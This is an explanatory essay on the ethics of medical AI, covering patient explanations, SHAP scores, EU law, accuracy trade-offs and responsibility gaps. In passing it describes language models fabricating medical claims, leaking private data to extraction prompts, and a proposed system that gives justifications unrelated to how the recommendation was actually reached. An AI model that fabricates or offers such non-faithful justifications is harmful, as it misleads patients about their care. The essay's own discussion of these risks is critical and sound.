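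Kempt and colleagues still accept that AI may have to meet a higher standard than doctors, because a doctor, unlike a machine, can take responsibility for a rule of thumb she has chosen. They propose that authorities certify medical AI for its accuracy and reliability, much as they approve drugs for their effects and side effects. Doctors would then need to be able to interpret the results for patients, but not to explain in detail how the system reached them.

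The label "absolute" does not quite fit Bjerring and Busch, who devote a section to comparing AI with ordinary medicine. They also say that they are describing the ideals of patient-centred medicine, which real hospitals do not always meet. Doctors often explain things badly, which does not make the ideal a bad one but does matter for what hospitals should do. If Mary's alternative to the network is a doctor who gives her a fluent but mistaken explanation, she gains little by avoiding the network.

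Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, agree with Bjerring that a black box's recommendation alone is not enough for the patient, but they disagree with him about what else the patient needs. In their example, Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live to see her granddaughter's birth in six months. An algorithm designed to maximize quality-adjusted life-years, which combine length and quality of life, recommends palliative care. Her doctor would have chosen chemotherapy, but he follows the algorithm because it does better on average. Alice cannot tell whether the recommendation suits someone whose priority is to live until the birth.

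Muralidharan and colleagues argue that knowing how the algorithm works would often not help. Suppose that it recommends palliative care to a man called Hal partly because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in its data. If Hal learned this, he might reject advice that is good for him. It would be more useful for him to know that chemotherapy could give him six more months of life but cause nausea and mouth sores. Since he loves food, he could see why the treatment would not be worth it for him. They therefore propose a second AI system that produces such justifications, even if these do not match how the first system reached its answer. The doctor would check the medical claims, and the patient would judge whether the justification fits their values. They leave open whether such justifications should replace transparency or supplement it.

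This is the most useful of the replies, because it identifies what a patient can do with a reason. The proposal would help Mary choose between treatments if medical knowledge offered a good reason to prefer X to Z, but in Bjerring and Busch's version of the case it offers none. Muralidharan and colleagues concede in *Three Observations about Justifying AI* that the best decision will sometimes have no plausible medical justification, and that doctors who ignored the black box in all such cases would tend to make worse decisions. The proposal also helps less in the first case, because whether Mary's risk is 92 percent does not depend on her values, and the 2024 paper assumes that the AI may be reliable about facts.

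Others think that testing can largely justify the use of opaque systems. Sune Holm (2023) distinguishes the Validation View, on which doctors may use an opaque system once it has passed established tests of safety and reliability, from the Explanation View, on which they must also have access to an explanation of its output. He defends the Explanation View. Gerdes (2025), in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, argues that rigorous validation together with post-hoc explanations suited to the situation can support the autonomy of patients and doctors. Gerdes also denies that ranking treatments in advance undermines autonomy, since a ranking can spare patients from taking in too much at once.

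Mary could learn from validation that about 92 of every 100 women with her score go on to develop the disease, but she would need the post-hoc explanation to learn why she has that score. Gerdes thus accepts that patients need explanations but denies that black boxes make them unavailable.

More of the literature opposes a strict explainability requirement than supports one. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review of arguments about AI decision support, counts 27 publications that do not consider explainability necessary, though for some this depends on the context, and 17 that do. In *AI and shared decision-making*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues (2026) found 30 conceptual papers on how AI affects shared decisions and only six experimental studies. They also describe research in which patients who had undergone colorectal surgery saw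 predictive AI as an adviser to the surgeon and wanted surgeons to be able to depart from its recommendations when necessary. This matches Bjerring and Busch's view of these systems as decision aids, but it is in tension with an obligation to follow them.

### The statistical individual

In their 2020 paper, Bjerring and Busch mostly set aside the worry that data cannot capture what makes someone a person. They returned to it in 2024 with the idea of the statistical individual. A machine-learning algorithm represents someone as a point in a space with one dimension for each property it uses. It places her in a reference class of people with similar values for those properties and predicts that she will probably behave as they do. The statistical individual consists of the properties that put her in the class and those the algorithm infers from her membership.

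Philosophers usually describe personal identity in terms of something that links a person's past to her future. On the biological view, this link is her survival as the same living organism. On the psychological view, it is the continuity of her memories, beliefs and desires, and on the narrative view, it is the life story that gives her experiences their meaning. Bjerring and Busch argue that the statistical individual need not have any of these links, because the algorithm projects her future from statistical patterns among people who resemble her.

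One of their examples is ASTA, a discontinued Danish algorithm that estimated unemployed people's risk of long-term unemployment. Its 50 inputs included whether the person allowed the job centre to send text messages, how many social workers were involved in the case, the average time of day of their meetings and the longitude of the person's home. Hardly anyone would mention their longitude when describing their working life. Bjerring and Busch call such properties "non-self-relatable" and suggest that basing decisions on them may make people feel unfairly treated.

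ASTA probably didn't represent anyone's identity, though. The biological and psychological views explain what makes someone the same person at two times. ASTA estimated a risk, and its estimate presupposed that the person who registered as unemployed in March was the one who might still be looking for work in December. An insurer likewise makes no claim about who a driver is when it charges her more because of her postcode.

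The complaint about strange properties still holds despite this objection, and it applies to Mary. If her risk estimate of 92 percent depends on her distance to work and how much coffee she drinks, her doctor could list every variable for her and she would still be unable to connect the risk with anything she understands about her body or her life.

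## Explanation, accuracy and responsibility in automated decisions

Mary's doctor could not explain her 92 percent risk in terms that meant anything to her. In papers with Munch and Mainz, Bjerring asks what hospitals owe patients in her position and how far hospitals may rely on machines.

### When people have a right to an explanation

A right to explanation is a person's moral claim to know why an automated system reached its decision about them. In *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, Munch and Bjerring (2024) give two reasons for recognising this right. People who understand a decision can better choose what to do next, and they can notice and contest errors or unfair treatment. Munch and Bjerring allow exceptions in emergencies and for patients who could not understand the explanation.

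Many philosophers think the right to an explanation depends on how much is at stake. In *Algorithmic decision-making: The right to explanation and the significance of stakes*, Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024) examine a version of this view that they call the Simple Stakes Thesis, on which people have a right to an explanation of high-stakes decisions but not of low-stakes ones. They argue that this is too simple, because a person may have a right to an explanation of a low-stakes decision if it belongs to a pattern of decisions that together have high stakes.

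An invented case shows why this makes the right hard to apply. A hospital's scheduling algorithm postpones Omar's quarterly check-up by two weeks. The delay does him no harm, so on the simple view the hospital owes him no explanation. But the algorithm does the same every time, and by the twelfth check-up he is almost six months behind schedule, long enough for a tumour to spread. No single postponement made the delay dangerous. If the hospital owes him an explanation only from the sixth postponement on, someone has to justify choosing the sixth over the fifth. If it owes him one from the start, it may have to explain almost everything its algorithms do, since any small decision could start a pattern.

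Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right altogether in *No right to an explanation*. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but argue that such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. Omar's case partly supports their argument, because an auditor who compared the waiting times of thousands of patients would probably find the pattern sooner than Omar would by asking about one letter.

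Their objection is less convincing in Mary's case. She has to choose a treatment, and she could not learn from an audit of the system why it ranked hormonal treatment so low. The argument for a right therefore seems strongest when people have to act on a decision themselves, which is not always when the stakes are highest.

### The cost of explaining

The right to an explanation costs more to provide as it covers more decisions. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that calling something a right means that only very high costs could justify not providing it. She added that some might object to a duty to explain every decision because of such costs.

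Munch and Bjerring call this the cost problem. Hospitals would have to pay for computing power, specialists and maintenance, but Munch and Bjerring think the main expense would be the staff who put technical results into words each patient can understand. That expense grows with the number of patients.

Their example of a technical result is a set of SHAP scores, which measure how much each input moved a prediction. SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", starts from the system's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and the patient's own prediction among the inputs:

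prediction = average prediction + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₙ

Each *φ* is the score of one input. Suppose a system estimates cancer risk at 12 percent on average and at 40 percent for one patient. The scores might be +20 points for the size of her tumour, +11 for its density, +2 for her family history and −5 for her age, which add up to the 28-point difference. These scores measure how much each input changed the estimate and do not identify the cause of the disease.

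Munch and Bjerring propose that a language model could do most of the translating. A hospital would collect a varied set of cases, each with the patient's data, the prediction and the SHAP scores. For each case, medical experts would write explanations that answer questions patients might ask. The hospital would then train the model on these examples until it could answer new patients similarly, for example by telling someone that the size and density of a tumour mattered most and family history only a little. Munch and Bjerring point to an existing prototype, TalkToModel, which lets people ask in ordinary language why a system made a prediction and how the prediction would change if the data were different.

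They identify three risks:

- **Discrimination.** Patients have to put their questions into words, and people of higher social and economic status are on average better at this. A doctor can also see that a patient looks confused, which a text-based model cannot.
- **Fabrication.** Language models sometimes make things up. A patient who wrongly learns that her illness is genetic may see no point in changing how she lives.
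- **Privacy.** A model may reveal confidential information from its training data, and an attacker may write prompts designed to extract it.

The risk of discrimination is somewhat lower in 2026 because models now accept speech and images. A patient who writes badly can talk instead, and a model with camera access may detect a puzzled look. But patients still have to know what to ask. According to a policy brief cited in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026), between 22 and 58 percent of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding and using health information.

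Fabrication remains a problem. A simple program can check the weight that the model's explanation to a patient gives each input against the SHAP scores, but it cannot check claims about what caused the illness, because the scores contain no information about that. Munch and Bjerring suggest checking the model's claims against medical literature and having people review the most consequential explanations, which would bring back some of the cost.

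The privacy risk has probably grown, because a recording of someone's face or voice is harder to anonymize than a typed question. The remedies Munch and Bjerring recommend are still relevant. They include limiting who can use the model and adding statistical noise during training so that nobody can recover an individual's data from its answers.

### Whether the explanations are worth having

SHAP is a post-hoc method, so its scores only approximate how the black-box system works. If the approximation is poor, a language model will only make a bad explanation easier to read. Critics have called such explanations "fool's gold". In one experiment, post-hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

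Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an approximation can still be useful. Human experts also give explanations that do not match how they reached their judgements, and people still rely on those explanations. In one study the paper cites, radiologists working with AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they could see heat maps of the areas that influenced the system than with the black box alone. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, post-hoc explanations helped users predict how changing a system's inputs would change its output.

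Hatherley and colleagues do not think such explanations solve the whole black-box problem, and they acknowledge studies in which explanations made people more likely to defer to the machine or made human–AI teams perform worse. Their best evidence also concerns doctors, and a heat map that helps a radiologist find a lesion doesn't necessarily help the patient understand her diagnosis.

In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current explainability methods leave many reasonable questions from patients unanswered. A patient may want to know why the diagnosis is one disease rather than another, what alternatives the doctor considered, or why the doctor followed the system's advice. Ploug and Holm say that most current methods describe how a system works in general. SHAP is an exception because it produces scores for each patient, but those scores alone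 cannot tell a patient why her doctor agreed with the system. A language model trained on them would need other information to answer that question, or would have to refer her to the doctor.

*Justifiability and AI* (2026) takes the more radical position that people can trust a model nobody can explain, as long as there are good reasons for accepting its results. In "Deep learning models and the limits of explainable artificial intelligence" (listed under 2025 on PhilArchive), Bjerring, Mainz and Munch instead ask whether developers can make deep-learning models transparent without making them less accurate. If they can, hospitals will less often have to choose between a good explanation and a good prediction.

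### What EU law gives patients

The moral right is broader than the legal one. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Tech Policy Press, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*). Lawyers have long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. According to Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, the EU's Court of Justice arguably confirmed such a right in a 2025 case about the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

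In hospitals, a doctor usually makes the final decision, so most medical AI falls outside this rule. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because human oversight is meant to protect patients but may weaken their legal claim to an explanation. But the court has read the rule rather broadly, as a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc notes, so a patient may still have a claim if her doctor simply passes on the system's recommendation.

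Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies even when a person makes the final decision. Ankolekar presents the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven recommendations, but Article 86 covers only the uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, which include emergency triage but not most diagnostic software. The National Law Review reports in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For now, a patient like Mary would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national rules about informed consent.

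### Using a less accurate system

In 2020 Bjerring and Busch argued that doctors should, other things being equal, follow a source that is more accurate than they are. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, describe what can happen when other things are not equal. They define accuracy as the share of predictions that are correct:

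accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all predictions

A true positive is a sick person whom the system identifies as sick, and a true negative is a healthy person whom it identifies as healthy. Mainz and colleagues argue that a hospital can have good reason to use a system even if it is less accurate than the best doctor reasonably available. They deliberately consider difficult cases, in which the diseases are deadly and the systems decide without a doctor.

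One reason is that if a system costs less than doctors, the hospital can spend the savings on other patients. Mainz and colleagues cite an estimate that AI screening for diabetic eye disease could save Singapore about $15 million a year by 2050. The estimate assumes no loss of accuracy, so it shows that the savings can be large, but not that they would justify using a less accurate system. Mainz and colleagues add that when AI does worse than doctors, the difference is usually small. In a review of studies on X-rays and other images of bones and joints, AI did worse in 3.8 percent of the studies, by about 5 percent on average.

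Mainz and colleagues set several limits to this argument. A system that is no better than tossing a coin is useless however cheap it is, and patients may be entitled to a minimum level of accuracy. The savings must also produce a greater medical benefit than the hospital gives up. Suppose a cheaper system misses a few more stomach cancers, and the hospital spends the savings on better treatment for a much larger number of broken ankles. Many philosophers would call this unjust even if it increased total welfare. They do not take sides, but say their argument at least covers cases where a hospital accepts less accuracy for a milder disease to do more about a more severe one. A hospital that puts its savings into the general budget cannot show that it meets this condition.

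The other reason is speed, which the three had already defended with Sissel Godtfredsen in "Why algorithmic speed can be more important than algorithmic accuracy" (2022). They argue that speed can matter more than accuracy if a slow decision has severe consequences and unnecessary treatment is acceptable compared with late treatment or none. Their example is sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that kills roughly 30 percent of those who develop it. Each hour that treatment is delayed raises the risk of death by about 8 percent. A system called Sepsis Watch can predict sepsis a median of five hours before symptoms appear, and the usual treatment, antibiotics and fluids, is fairly safe.

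In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a disease that is always fatal if undetected. Doctors detect 95 percent of cases, but so late that only half of those detected survive. An AI system detects 90 percent, early enough for 80 percent of those detected to survive.

| | Doctors | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Patients detected | 950 | 900 |
| Survival among those detected | 50% | 80% |
| Survivors | 475 | 720 |

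The system misses 50 more patients than the doctors do, but 245 more people survive.

The 95 and 90 percent in this example are detection rates, not accuracy, though Mainz and colleagues conflate the two in their own sepsis example. To calculate accuracy, we also need to know how many healthy people the doctors and the system each wrongly identify as sick. Suppose the hospital also tests 9,000 healthy people, and the doctors wrongly identify 90 of them as sick and the system 450. The doctors' accuracy is then 98.6 percent and the system's is 94.5 percent. Using the system saves 245 lives but leads to 360 more unnecessary treatments. This is clearly worthwhile if the treatment is a course of antibiotics, but much less clearly so if it is the removal of both breasts.

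The argument is sound if a hospital must choose between the system and its doctors, but it rarely has to. It could treat the 900 patients whom the system detects early and have doctors examine everyone else later. If the doctors caught 95 of the remaining 100 and half of those survived, about 47 more people would live. Doctors may also miss some of those 100 because they are hard cases, but the combination would still save at least as many lives as the system alone. Speed is therefore a good reason to use a less accurate system first, but a weaker reason to let it decide alone.

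### When nobody is responsible

If a system decides alone and makes a harmful mistake, there may be no person who is fully responsible, even though a person who had made the same mistake would have been. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Most of them think such gaps are bad, and Christian List argues that society should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if someone, or the system itself, is fit to be held responsible.

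Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, argue that responsibility gaps also have some value. They imagine a government choosing whether officials or an AI system will decide who receives financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes, so the same number of people would be wrongly refused. But if officials decide, some of them will also be responsible for wronging someone, which is bad for those officials.

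Being responsible for wrongdoing is bad partly because of what may follow, such as blame, punishment and guilt. Drawing on the philosopher Victor Tadros, Munch and colleagues argue that it is also bad in itself. Suppose your daughter Anna has been in a fight with another woman, Dora. One attacked and the other only defended herself, but nobody will ever find out which was which. You would still hope that Anna was not the attacker, even though it would not affect what happens to her. If it is bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing, the government has some reason to choose the machine. Munch and colleagues do not claim that this reason is decisive, and they assume for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist.

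An obvious reply is that officials also do good when they decide correctly, and a machine would deprive them of that. Munch and colleagues answer that doing wrong may be worse for someone than doing right is good, and that even if the two are equal, people who are usually wrong would be better off without the responsibility. Suppose that responsibility for a correct decision is worth +10 and for a wrong one −10. For people who are right four times out of ten, the expected value of being responsible for a decision is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, compared with 0 if a machine decides.

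They admit that such a poor record is unlikely in practice, and with a better one the calculation favours people. For a doctor who is right nine times out of ten, the expected value is +8. To reverse that result, responsibility for a wrong decision would have to be more than nine times as bad as responsibility for a correct one is good. This might be true of a recruiter who rejects people because of their race, one of the paper's examples, but it is hard to believe of a careful doctor who makes an honest mistake.

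The argument also leaves out what victims may need. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish gaps in culpability, which concern blame, from gaps in accountability, which concern who must explain and answer for a decision. Munch and colleagues give a reason to welcome gaps in culpability. A family whose application the machine wrongly refused still needs someone to correct the mistake and explain how it happened, though they may not need anyone to feel guilty. A government could shield its officials from blame and still require one of them to answer to the family.

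### Will AI take over clinical decisions?

In 2024 Bjerring took part in a written debate in the *Future Healthcare Journal* on whether AI will replace clinical decision-making within our lifetimes. *The FHJ debate* (Hatherley, Kinderlerer and colleagues, 2024) sets out both sides. Joshua Hatherley drafted the case that AI will do so, with Bjerring and Munch as co-authors.

Hatherley, Bjerring and Munch expect both hospitals and patients to drive the replacement of doctors by AI. They consider this future likely without radical changes to health systems and regulation, but neither inevitable nor necessarily desirable. In their view, hospitals under financial pressure will give AI systems more authority because these systems are cheaper and faster than doctors, and because automated record-keeping would produce better training data. Patients will turn to AI because it costs less and gives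 them more control, and some will prefer it because it seems more caring.

Anne Kinderlerer and Lynsey Threlfall counter that clinical decision-making is more than finding patterns in data, because doctor and patient also have to reach a shared understanding of the illness and agree on a plan. They also point out that large IT projects in healthcare often fail, and that models which looked accurate in development have turned out to be ineffective or unsafe in hospitals.

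The two sides disagree less than the title suggests, because Bjerring's side counts doctors as replaced even if they remain involved, provided AI systems have the final authority. The forecast could therefore come true even if Kinderlerer and Threlfall are right that patients will always need to talk to a doctor. Clinicians want AI to remain an aid, according to interviews in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* and *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. But the forecast is based on the incentives of hospitals and patients, so clinicians' wishes count against it only if clinicians have enough influence to resist. The record of failed IT projects is better evidence against the forecast, at least on how soon the change will come.
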